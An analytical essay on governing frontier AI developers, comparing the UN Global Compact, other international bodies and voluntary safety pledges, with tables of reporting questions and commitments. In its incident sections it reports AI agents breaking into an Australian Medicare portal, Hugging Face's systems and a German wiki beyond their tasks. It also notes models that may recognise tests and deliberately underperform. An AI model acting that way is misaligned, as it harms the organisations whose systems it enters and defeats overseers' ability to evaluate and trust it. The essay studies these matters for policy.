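Many ordinary companies seem to need the help. The Navigator cites a March 2026 report by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. Nearly 90 per cent of the companies surveyed had not committed to any named framework for governing AI. Thirteen per cent had a policy to ensure human oversight of AI systems, and 5 per cent carried out ethical impact assessments.

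Large technology companies have more policies but a similar gap between policy and practice. The World Benchmarking Alliance found in 2024 that, of the 200 largest digital companies, 71 had published AI principles, 29 disclosed how they put such principles into practice, and 16 had assessed the effects of their AI on human rights. This resembles the pattern in KLD's ratings, where easier steps were more common than more demanding ones. An AI principle that companies could meet just by having a policy would probably attract many signatures and change little.

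### Five questions for an AI developer

If the Compact had an AI principle, it could add questions for frontier developers to the yearly report. The five examples below are mainly about events and dates, because a company can answer a question about its policies without having done anything.

| Question | What outsiders could check | What they would have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Which models did the company release this year, and which more capable models did it use only internally? | The released models | The internal models |
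| Which tests for dangerous capabilities did it run on each model before release, on what dates, and with what results? | Tests that the company or an outside tester described in public | Unpublished tests, and how hard the testers tried to bring out dangerous behaviour |
| What test result would have stopped a release, when did the company set that limit, and did any model reach it? | The limit, if the company published it before the tests | Whether the company moved an unpublished limit once it had seen the results |
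| Which safety incidents did it find, when did it find each one, and which authority did it notify, on what date? | Incidents that an authority confirms or that became public in another way | Incidents that nobody outside the company knows about |
| Which of its published safety commitments did it weaken or drop, and why? | The changes, by comparing the old and new texts | The reasons |

A self-reported questionnaire works best for the question on weakened commitments, because campaigners could keep copies of a developer's earlier promises and expose a false answer within hours. The questions on tests, release limits and incidents matter more for safety, but outsiders could verify the answers only if the information was already public, and the Compact does not check reports.

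A company can also mislead without lying, which may be a bigger problem than false answers. It can describe twenty tests that went well and leave out the one that went badly, or decide that a worrying event was not serious enough to count as an "incident". The Compact would have to define terms like "incident" itself and stop developers from skipping questions, which the current form sometimes allows.

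Companies' self-reports appear to reflect presentation as well as substance. *Between Substance and Symbolism* (Tobón-Orozco, Pla-Barber and Alegre, 2025) studied the climate commitments that 271 Colombian members of the Compact reported between 2014 and 2019. Companies reported stronger commitments when they made more use of symbolic activities that make a company look legitimate to outsiders, which the paper calls "facades". The study did not measure emissions or compare members with non-members, so it cannot show whether the companies' conduct was good or bad, but it suggests that strong reported commitments are poor evidence of what a company actually does.

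The question on incidents would also put honest companies at a disadvantage. A developer that searched carefully for problems and reported thirty would look worse than one that barely looked and reported two. Because a questionnaire can't verify how carefully each developer searched, an independent auditor would need to examine both companies' dated test results and incident logs and speak to the staff who wrote them.

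Developers would also need a reason to accept such access. The threat of removal from a public list is unlikely to be enough, but the S&P index suggests another approach. Elliott and Ko argue that when an outside institution makes membership more valuable, the Compact may be able to tighten its rules without losing members. A government could make membership more valuable by buying AI systems only from developers in good standing. This would improve conduct only if good standing depended on the auditor's findings, because otherwise developers could gain the benefit by joining without being more careful.

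It would be hard to tell whether any of this worked. Berliner and Prakash could compare 42 members with nearly 3,000 other companies, but there are only about a dozen frontier developers, too few for that kind of study. Researchers would have to follow each developer over time, using a record of incidents that the companies did not compile themselves. That record would have to start before the first developer joined, so that researchers could compare its conduct before and after.

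## How frontier AI developers differ from companies already in partnerships

Only about a dozen companies develop frontier AI, but international bodies have dealt with small, secretive and dangerous industries before. Vaccine makers fill orders paid for by Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccines for poorer countries. Telecoms operators join the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Private security contractors, which supply guards to governments and companies, submit to audits by an association. Mining companies explore the deep seabed under contracts with the International Seabed Authority, a body created by a treaty between states. If AI developers closely resembled one of these industries, an international body could copy what already works there.

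The table gives the typical case for each kind of company.

| | Vaccine maker | Telecoms operator | Security contractor | Seabed mining company | Frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs from the body or its members | Large, predictable orders | Radio spectrum free of interference | Contracts | Exclusive rights to a site | Little from the body; chip exports and market access from some members |
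| Where the harm lies | Mostly in the product | Mostly in conduct, such as helping a government spy on callers | In conduct, such as guards' use of force | In conduct, such as damage to the seabed | In both |
| Who can observe it | Doctors, patients and regulators | Regulators and other operators for interference; often only the operator for spying | Victims, witnesses and clients | Mainly the company, because the sites are kilometres deep | The developer, if it looks; sometimes the victim |
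| Firms and home states that matter | Dozens of firms in several regions | Hundreds of firms in almost every state | Hundreds of firms in many states | About twenty firms, each with a state that vouches for it | About a dozen firms, nearly all in the United States or China |
| Ties to national security | Strong in a pandemic | Strong | Very strong | Growing, because of demand for metals | Very strong |
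| Speed of change | Usually years for a new vaccine | About a decade between mobile generations | Slow in methods, fast in the places they work | Exploration contracts last fifteen years | Months between models |

AI developers resemble companies already in partnerships in several ways. Security contractors are just as close to their governments' defence work. Seabed mining involves a similarly small number of firms, and the damage it does to the ocean floor is at least as hard for outsiders to see as a fault in an AI model.

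A security company can dismiss a violent guard, and a vaccine maker can recall a bad batch, but an AI developer cannot always withdraw a harmful model. It can withdraw one that runs on its own servers, but if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), it cannot recall the copies. DeepSeek and Alibaba both publish weights. Developers can also cause harm through their own conduct, for example by giving an untested model access to the internet.

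The small number of firms also makes them harder to discipline. The UN Global Compact can remove thousands of members without losing its purpose, but an AI body that expelled Google or OpenAI would lose access to a large part of the industry it existed to oversee, and the company would know this.

### What an international body can withhold

The largest difference is in what the companies need. Companies already in partnerships need things to which the international body or its members can attach conditions. A mining company that breaks its contract can lose its site, and nobody else can offer it an equivalent one, at least while governments respect the Authority's monopoly. A vaccine maker that fails a quality check may lose orders from dozens of countries. Uncertified security contractors lose business if governments hire only certified firms. Telecoms operators need governments to keep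 to the frequency plans negotiated at the ITU, because signals from across a border could otherwise disrupt their networks.

An AI developer mainly needs advanced chips, electricity, capital and customers. Nvidia designs most of the chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Utilities and local authorities decide whether a new data centre gets power, while investors and larger technology companies provide the money. Governments set the terms for selling in their countries. The UN controls none of this, so if a UN body expelled OpenAI, the company could still train its next model on schedule.

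The UN can offer developers a better reputation, a chance to be heard and some influence over future standards. These have some value, but research on the Global Compact suggests that large companies will take inexpensive steps to benefit from association with the UN, and few expensive ones. Delaying a model for months of further testing would be expensive.

This difference is not permanent, because the older bodies also had to acquire their bargaining power. Gavi's orders depend on money that governments and other donors chose to pool. The Seabed Authority can grant mining rights only because states agreed that no country owns the international seabed. States could do something similar for AI by agreeing to buy, or admit to their markets, only systems from developers that meet common rules. Market access is probably the easiest to pool, since every country controls access to its own market.

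Chips would be much harder to coordinate internationally than radio frequencies. Governments coordinate frequencies because interference hurts all of them, but they have no such shared interest in chip exports. A few governments, above all the United States, control exports of the most advanced chips. The United States uses its controls to slow down China, and would have little reason to hand them to an organisation in which China has a vote.

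Developers may want a limit on their rivals, which only governments acting together could impose. Jose and Thomas (2026) reported in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* that in September 2026, leading AI companies warned the UN Security Council about the risks of AI and appealed to governments to work together. If the companies meant what they said, each would benefit from an agreement that bound them all, because none would fall behind the others by testing a model for longer.

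It is hard to know how much frontier developers would give in return. Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept the need for regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals. A developer gives up far less by making a speech in New York than by opening its test records to inspectors.

### Whether companies or states hold the decisive power

Chesterman argues that the most important divide in AI may be between public and private, rather than between East and West or North and South. The methods behind systems such as ChatGPT began in publicly funded universities, but by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI index tracked. Governments outside the European Union have been wary of new laws, fearing that they would lose a competitive advantage or drive innovation elsewhere. When they have used existing laws,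 such as those on competition and copyright, against technology companies, the companies' lawyers have outmatched theirs.

According to Chesterman, private firms now make many of the most important decisions about AI, including what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. A small number of firms also control the computing power, cloud services and models that everyone else depends on. A state can sign an agreement on AI and be unable to keep it, because the people who would have to change their plans work for a company.

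*Silicon Sovereigns* compares today's technology companies to the East India Company, which in the early nineteenth century had its own army and, by Chesterman's figures, controlled half of global trade. Chesterman accepts that technology companies lack that economic and military strength, but considers their cultural and political influence arguably greater.

States still have the power to stop these companies. They can restrict exports, refuse to buy, and require a licence to sell. Britain took over the East India Company's territories and armies in 1858. China showed similar power over its technology companies between 2020 and 2023. Chesterman calls this the only successful break-up of such companies and cites Alibaba's division into six units, although all six stayed under one parent company.

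Chesterman accepts much of this reply. American export controls have shown that Washington can limit who gets the chips needed to train frontier models. But he also points out how much depends on who is in office. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended export controls to the weights of some advanced models. The Trump administration declined to enforce that rule and moved to rescind it, but kept and adapted the controls on chips. By mid-2026 the Trump administration, worried about cybersecurity, had arranged for government scrutiny of frontier models before release, but the scheme was voluntary and the benchmarking process was classified.

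Procurement has similar limits. The US Department of Defense's dispute with Anthropic showed that a large customer can punish a developer. But Anthropic had asked that its model not be used for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance, so the government was using its buying power to remove a restriction on its own use of AI. An international body that hoped to use a customer's buying power to promote safety would depend on what that customer wanted.

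More countries can use licensing. China already requires many public AI services to register before launch. Australia has no frontier developer and makes no advanced chips. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, it refused to exempt OpenAI and Anthropic from copyright law, so they must negotiate with Australian rights holders to train on their work. A developer could respond by leaving Australia, a market of 27 million people, but leaving the European Union or a group of countries with the same rule would be much harder.

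Chesterman's argument is weaker than the reply's on whether states could control AI developers, but stronger on whether they currently do. A government can cut off a company's chips or ban its product, but these are blunt measures. To decide whether a particular model needs another month of testing, officials need to know what the tests found, and the company holds most of that information. An international body lacks both the blunt powers and the information.

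### Who finds out when something goes wrong

An incident in Australia in 2026 shows how little a government may know. In an internal test of its agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, OpenAI asked one to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages the government released to parliament.

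Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

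The damage was small because the portal held statistics and no individual patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister described the information as not particularly sensitive (WBOI, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke*, 2026). But the government's systems did not detect the breach.

OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of evaluation and training runs. It told Australia on 10 September, in an email to an address meant for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. The agency that runs the portal first saw the email the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived. According to WBOI, officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September.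 The prime minister announced the breach two days later.

OpenAI took up to 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email to discover the breach. It then knew for at least 29 days before telling the government, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports. A legal deadline for notifying governments could have shortened the second period, but it would not have shortened the first unless OpenAI had also monitored its agents more closely.

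Australia plans to introduce such a duty. OpenAI and Anthropic told its parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary. The Standard reports that the government accepted a review's recommendation of mandatory reporting for cyber incidents and "misaligned behaviour", meaning behaviour that a model's developer did not intend. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, with a regulator that can evaluate models and impose significant penalties.

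Others sometimes learn of an AI incident before the developer does. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation said OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted. In another case, a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story, and that unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks.

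Incident reporting is less reliable for AI than for vaccines. A patient with a bad reaction usually sees a doctor, who can report it to a regulator without asking the manufacturer. An organisation may not notice that an AI agent has entered its systems, or may not be able to tell whose agent it was. An international body that relied on victims' complaints would have learned of the Hugging Face intrusion but not the one in Australia.

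### What an outside reviewer can see

Some developers let outsiders examine their safety claims. In August 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the conclusion as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and were not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk.

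METR reviewed an internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Those examples led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A government official who read only the public version would therefore have overestimated the monitoring and had no way of knowing it.

The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, had access only to Anthropic's report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication process. Anthropic has since announced wider access for independent evaluators, and METR expects different terms in future.

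Access on these terms has already produced criticism. An earlier assessment, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, drew on additional non-public material and found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic has also used its power to redact, removing the analysis of possible bottlenecks from METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, along with some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk.

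Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing critical reviews of its work. But an international body could not base its oversight on permission that each developer can withdraw. It would need a right of access, written into a law or a contract, and a rule on redactions applied by someone other than the developer.

### Yearly reports and monthly models

Even a frank report can be out of date by the time people read it. Anthropic's August report described its models as of 15 July 2026, when the company was using its most capable model only internally. METR's review appeared on 20 October, more than three months after that date, and by then Anthropic had released a newer model, Opus 5.

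Yearly reporting would lag well behind frontier developers' model releases. A member of the UN Global Compact that filed its report on 31 July and released a model the next day could wait a year before reporting on it. By then, a leading developer would probably have replaced the model, perhaps more than once. The same delay matters little for a seabed mining company with a fifteen-year contract.

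The problem may be getting worse. Mowshowitz reports that METR, in its study of Anthropic, estimated that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Even at the bottom of that range, a yearly report would have to cover about 30 per cent more change than at the earlier rate.

More frequent reports would help a little, but fixed reporting dates suit this industry badly. It would make more sense to require a report when certain events occur, such as a company starting to use a more capable model internally or discovering a breach. A yearly report could still cover matters that change more slowly, such as a company's safety policy.

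### Microsoft, Baidu and the drug makers

The two groups overlap, since some AI developers have already joined international bodies. Microsoft and Baidu, for example, both develop AI models and are long-standing members of the UN Global Compact.

But we can learn little about frontier AI from their long membership, because their good standing does not depend on how they test a model. The differences in the table come from training frontier models, so they apply to the part of a diversified company that does this training, even when the rest resembles an ordinary UN partner.

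Governments could have more influence over a diversified company. Microsoft sells office software and cloud services to public bodies around the world, so governments that objected to its AI work could together threaten that business. Anthropic has no comparable older business to lose. But Microsoft can fund its AI work from other revenue, which makes it less dependent on investors. It also rents computing power to other developers, so governments that wanted to attach safety conditions to computing power would need companies like Microsoft to help enforce those conditions on their own competitors and customers.

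Drug makers also know their products better than regulators do, which makes it harder to claim that AI developers' information advantage is unusual. Some drug makers have hidden what they knew. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty in the United States to charges that included failing to give the regulator safety data on Avandia, a diabetes drug. Governments have continued to regulate medicines despite such cases.

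Drug regulators cope with the information gap partly because they control access to the market. A company that wants to sell a new drug must first submit its trial results, and the regulator can refuse approval if they are inadequate. Hospitals and independent doctors carry out many of the trials, so people outside the company also hold some of the evidence. Governments could create similar arrangements for AI, and to that extent the gap results more from a lack of law than from anything specific to the technology.

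Unlike a drug in a trial, an AI model might behave differently because it is being tested. Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that its models may recognise tests more often than its researchers believe, and that a model could deliberately underperform in one (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). A regulator and a developer could therefore both have every test result and still not know how the model would behave in ordinary use.

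The other difference is that an AI model can harm outsiders before anyone sells it. An unapproved drug mostly endangers the people who agree to take it in a trial, but a developer can use an unreleased model inside the company and give it internet access. A rule that applied only once a model was sold would not have covered the agent that entered the Medicare portal.

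## Safety pledges that AI developers make to governments

Since 2023, frontier AI developers have made several sets of safety pledges to governments. Companies and officials usually agree on a short text, senior executives endorse it at a summit or a White House event, and each company then carries it out in its own way. Unlike the UN Global Compact's principles, these pledges deal directly with how companies test and release models. But most lack the Compact's yearly deadline and its public list of companies that missed it.

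### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple followed in July 2024, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

The companies promised to red-team their models, which means having staff and outsiders attack them to find dangers such as help with biological weapons. They agreed to share with governments and each other what they learned about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who reported security flaws. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-made content, publish reports on their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change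 and cancer.

The July version covered only models more powerful overall than all the existing models already released, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that trained a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 had therefore promised nothing about it. In September the White House changed the version to cover models more powerful than the company's own best.

The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues took effect. The White House set up no system to monitor the companies' compliance or tell the public what they had done. The government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but it did not undo the commitments.

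### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using wording from the commitments. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. A company scored a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

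The sixteen companies scored 53 per cent on average, ranging from 13 per cent for Apple to 83 per cent for OpenAI. They did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. Eleven, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero there; the exceptions were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The six highest scorers, each with at least 60 per cent, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The study cannot separate the effect of membership on whether companies keep their promises from the effect of signing early, because the same six were among the seven companies that signed first. They are also among the companies with the most money to spend on safety. Membership probably earns some points by itself, because three of the 30 indicators concern sharing information with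 other companies or through a forum.

Wang and colleagues state clearly that their scores measure public disclosure, though only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company that guarded its model weights well but said nothing about it would score zero on weight security, and it might have good reason for secrecy, since describing its defences could help a thief. The low scores on weight security therefore show that outsiders can't tell whether most companies kept this promise, but they are much weaker evidence that the companies broke it.

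The method can also make a company look better than it is. The researchers used no leaks, press reports or outside tests, so a company that described a poor programme well could still get the point. A yes-or-no indicator gives the same score for a safety team of five people as for one of five hundred. The study also did not measure what the companies were doing before July 2023, when some were probably already doing much of what they promised.

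Some companies scored low because the promise did not suit their business. Several of the sixteen mostly do not develop models, so they have few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring commitments to particular kinds of company, specifying what would count as meeting them, and having each company publish a report on its actions, perhaps after six months.

### The Seoul commitments

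The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 were more specific. Britain and South Korea secured them from sixteen companies for a summit in Seoul, as described in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. The signatories included most of the leading American developers, Mistral of France, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu of China. Four more companies joined later, including the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax.

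Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next full summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to explain how the company would measure severe risks and at what point it would consider them intolerable. If a company could not keep the risks below that point, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies would choose these limits themselves, with advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate.

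About ten of the original sixteen signatories met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed, so the Seoul pledge did not prompt those. Naver of South Korea published one in 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42 published theirs within about a week of the Paris summit, and xAI released a draft. Mistral and Zhipu were among those that missed the deadline.

The timing is fairly good evidence that the pledge had an effect, since so many companies are unlikely to have finished such documents in the same week by chance. A public deadline tied to a summit seems to have prompted large companies to act, even though missing it carried no penalty.

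The evidence on whether companies kept to their frameworks is less encouraging. xAI had said it would finish its draft within three months, but took about six. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model several weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused it of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about safety. Google said it was meeting its commitments, and no official body was responsible for deciding who was right.

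Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. Anthropic had promised not to train more dangerous models unless adequate safeguards were in place. In February 2026 it dropped that promise in its original form, arguing that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors continued. The same pressure to keep up with rivals limits what a learning forum could achieve. The Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model is the strongest in any of these texts, but each company decides what counts as dangerous and can later revise that judgment.

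The next two summits did not build on this promise. In Paris, frontier developers made no new set of safety pledges. At New Delhi in February 2026, developers made voluntary commitments to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages and cultural settings. These may be useful, especially in countries that AI companies have neglected, but they have little to do with catastrophic risk. Each host government chooses its own priorities, so one summit may not follow up on pledges made at the last.

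### The White House accord of September 2026

By September 2026, several developers had disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic alone had reported four such cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". ("Super intelligence" is the term the administration now uses for AI.)

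One of the companies, Meta, largely wrote the accord. According to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had the idea after talking to the Speaker of the House of Representatives at a state dinner for China's president. He circulated a draft, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support for it. Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and the heads of other technology companies attended the White House lunch without signing. Jeff Bezos of Amazon also attended.

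Companies that sign the accord commit to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that it does not hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

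This structure is familiar from banking and accounting, and it has one clear advantage over the 2023 commitments, which is that a company either has hired an auditor or has not. But none of the four layers commits a company to hold back a dangerous model, as companies promised to do in Seoul. A company could have all four in place and still release a model that its auditor considered unsafe.

The accord is not legally binding. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it includes no penalties, puts no agency in charge of compliance and does not specify what auditors must test. The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They say they will carry out the measures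 whether or not a law requires them.

The government has since taken a larger part. In October its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report rogue behaviour by their models, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December it met the signatories and agreed on dates for carrying out the accord, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

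| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
| End of 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt basic internal standards that the controls must meet |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check whether it is keeping to the accord |

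These dates make the accord much easier for outsiders to track. In January, anyone will be able to ask whether Meta has an auditor. But the accord sets no date for the auditor's work, so a company could sign a contract in December and have no findings a year later. Companies promise only that they "will aim to" hold the board meeting, in the White House wording quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The audit reports will go to the board committee, and the accord does not require anyone to publish them.

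LaCasse notes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the consequences for a company that misses a deadline are unknown. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could punish a company that breaks its public promises. The agency can already act against businesses that deceive consumers. A case would be strongest against a plain falsehood, such as a company announcing an auditor it had never hired. It would be much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", since the accord does not define the word. The agency would also have to be willing to bring a case against companies whose pledge the president himself had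 signed.

### The Dumfries House Principles

Britain's approach was broader and looser. In September 2026 King Charles III invited AI executives to Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland, to discuss whether they could support a common set of principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that works on relations with the United States, then ran confidential discussions on the text, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). The foundation published ten principles on 4 December. Participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic helped draft them, as did participants from Microsoft and Amazon, which had stayed out of the White House accord.

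Most of the principles are statements of values, such as that AI should serve people and the environment and be "safe, honest and transparent by design". Some passages are more specific, requiring that decisions to kill or convict someone, or to deny them care or liberty, stay with humans. Developers and the companies that deploy their systems "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms" (quoted in The National, *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology*, 2026).

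It is debatable whether the companies made a pledge at all. LaCasse refers to signatories, but *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the five-page document lists none. *‘Little Time To Lose’* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that no company formally signed and that the principles do not require reporting. Royal sources treated the companies' help with drafting and their attendance at the launch as signs of support. A company that later ignored a principle could still truthfully say it had never signed.

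The passage addressed to governments may be the most useful part of the Dumfries text. It describes absolute limits on biological weapons, AI that copies itself without human control, and attacks on critical systems, and acknowledges that these would need an international agreement. The limits are close to the agreed red lines that Chesterman considers missing from global governance. Britain, which takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies, wants the group's leaders to approve a global AI agreement in Manchester in November 2027. Companies that helped write the Dumfries text would find it awkward to oppose such limits there, although they could still argue about the details.

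### Reports under the Hiroshima code

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, has a more regular system. In October 2023 it published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, following talks known as the Hiroshima Process. The code lists eleven actions, such as finding and reducing risks before release, reporting incidents and investing in security. In February 2025 the OECD launched a framework that companies can use to report what they do under the code.

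A company fills in a questionnaire about how it identifies and manages risks, protects its systems, governs itself and deals with incidents. Other questions cover labelling AI-made content, safety research and using AI for public benefit. The OECD does not audit the answers, but publishes them on its website so that readers can compare companies.

About twenty organisations filed reports in the first round, which the OECD published in April 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, several large Japanese companies and some much smaller organisations. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers did not file reports.

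This framework is the closest AI equivalent in design to the Global Compact's yearly report. Its questions are much more relevant to frontier AI than the Compact's, but a company can answer most of them by describing its policies. For example, it could explain in detail how it decides whether a model is safe to release without reporting its decision on any particular model. The framework also has no equivalent of delisting, and a company that does not file a report does not appear.

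### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. These duties apply to every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, and are stricter for those whose models pose "systemic risk", a category that includes the most capable models.

Independent experts drafted the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice after consulting about a thousand participants, including AI companies, researchers and campaigners. It came out in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers of such models must assess them before release, send a report on each one to the European Commission's AI Office and, in many cases, bring in outside evaluators.

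The safety chapter also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning of it. By comparison, OpenAI knew about its agent's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal for at least 29 days before telling the government. The code would not have helped Australia directly, because reports go to European authorities, but it shows that companies are willing to accept much shorter deadlines.

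Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The first list of signatories included no Chinese developers.

A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the Act. Meta, which refused, has to show by other means that it complies, and the Commission has said that companies outside the code may receive more requests for information. From August 2026, the Commission can fine a company under the Act up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €200 billion in revenue, the maximum is €6 billion.

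This is probably why so many companies accepted a code that demands far more than the other pledges. They faced the duties either way, and signing gave them a clearer way to comply. An international body such as the UN could not get the same result just by copying the text, because it has no equivalent of the AI Act or the EU's market.

### How the pledges compare with the Global Compact

The table compares these arrangements with the Global Compact.

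| Arrangement | What companies promise | Who checks | What follows a breach | Chinese developers | How lasting it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Compact | Ten broad principles and a yearly report | Compact staff, but only that the report arrives | A public mark, then delisting | Baidu; Alibaba at least until 2024 | Permanent office since 2000 |
| White House, 2023 | Eight commitments, many of them vague | Nobody official | Nothing specified | None | Never withdrawn, but no follow-up system |
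| Seoul, 2024 | A published framework, with limits the company sets | Nobody official | Nothing specified | Zhipu, later 01.AI and MiniMax | Companies can rewrite their frameworks |
| White House accord, 2026 | Controls, audits and board review, some with dates | Auditors that the companies choose; a task force follows progress | Unknown | None | Depends on the administration |
| Dumfries House, 2026 | Broad values | Nobody | Nothing | None named | A single text |
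| Hiroshima reporting | Eleven actions and detailed answers | Readers of the OECD's website | Nothing specified | None in the first round | Run by a permanent organisation |
| EU code of practice | Detailed duties on testing, reports and incidents | The AI Office | Possible fines under the AI Act | None on the first list | Tied to a law |

The AI pledges are better than the Compact on substance. A company that kept its Seoul promises would have to decide in advance which risks were unacceptable, while a company can satisfy the Compact without mentioning its models. But the Compact is better at revealing when a company does nothing. A public list showed within weeks that Meta had missed its Compact deadline in July 2026, but no official list recorded that Mistral and Zhipu had missed their Seoul deadline in February 2025.

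An international body could easily fix this by publishing each company's promises, their due dates and a link to the evidence. It would not need the power to inspect or punish. The rush to publish before the Paris summit suggests that some developers would respond. This approach would work only for promises with a visible result, such as publishing a framework, and would not show whether a company followed its framework.

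Chinese participation is a harder problem. Baidu has belonged to the Compact since 2008, long before AI became a central issue between the US and Chinese governments. Zhipu joined the international Seoul pledge on frontier AI in May 2024, and eight months later the United States put it on a trade blacklist. Chinese developers have instead made pledges at home, and in December 2024 seventeen companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. These partly overlap with the Seoul pledge, including on red-teaming, so the two sides may disagree less about what a pledge should contain than about who should receive it.

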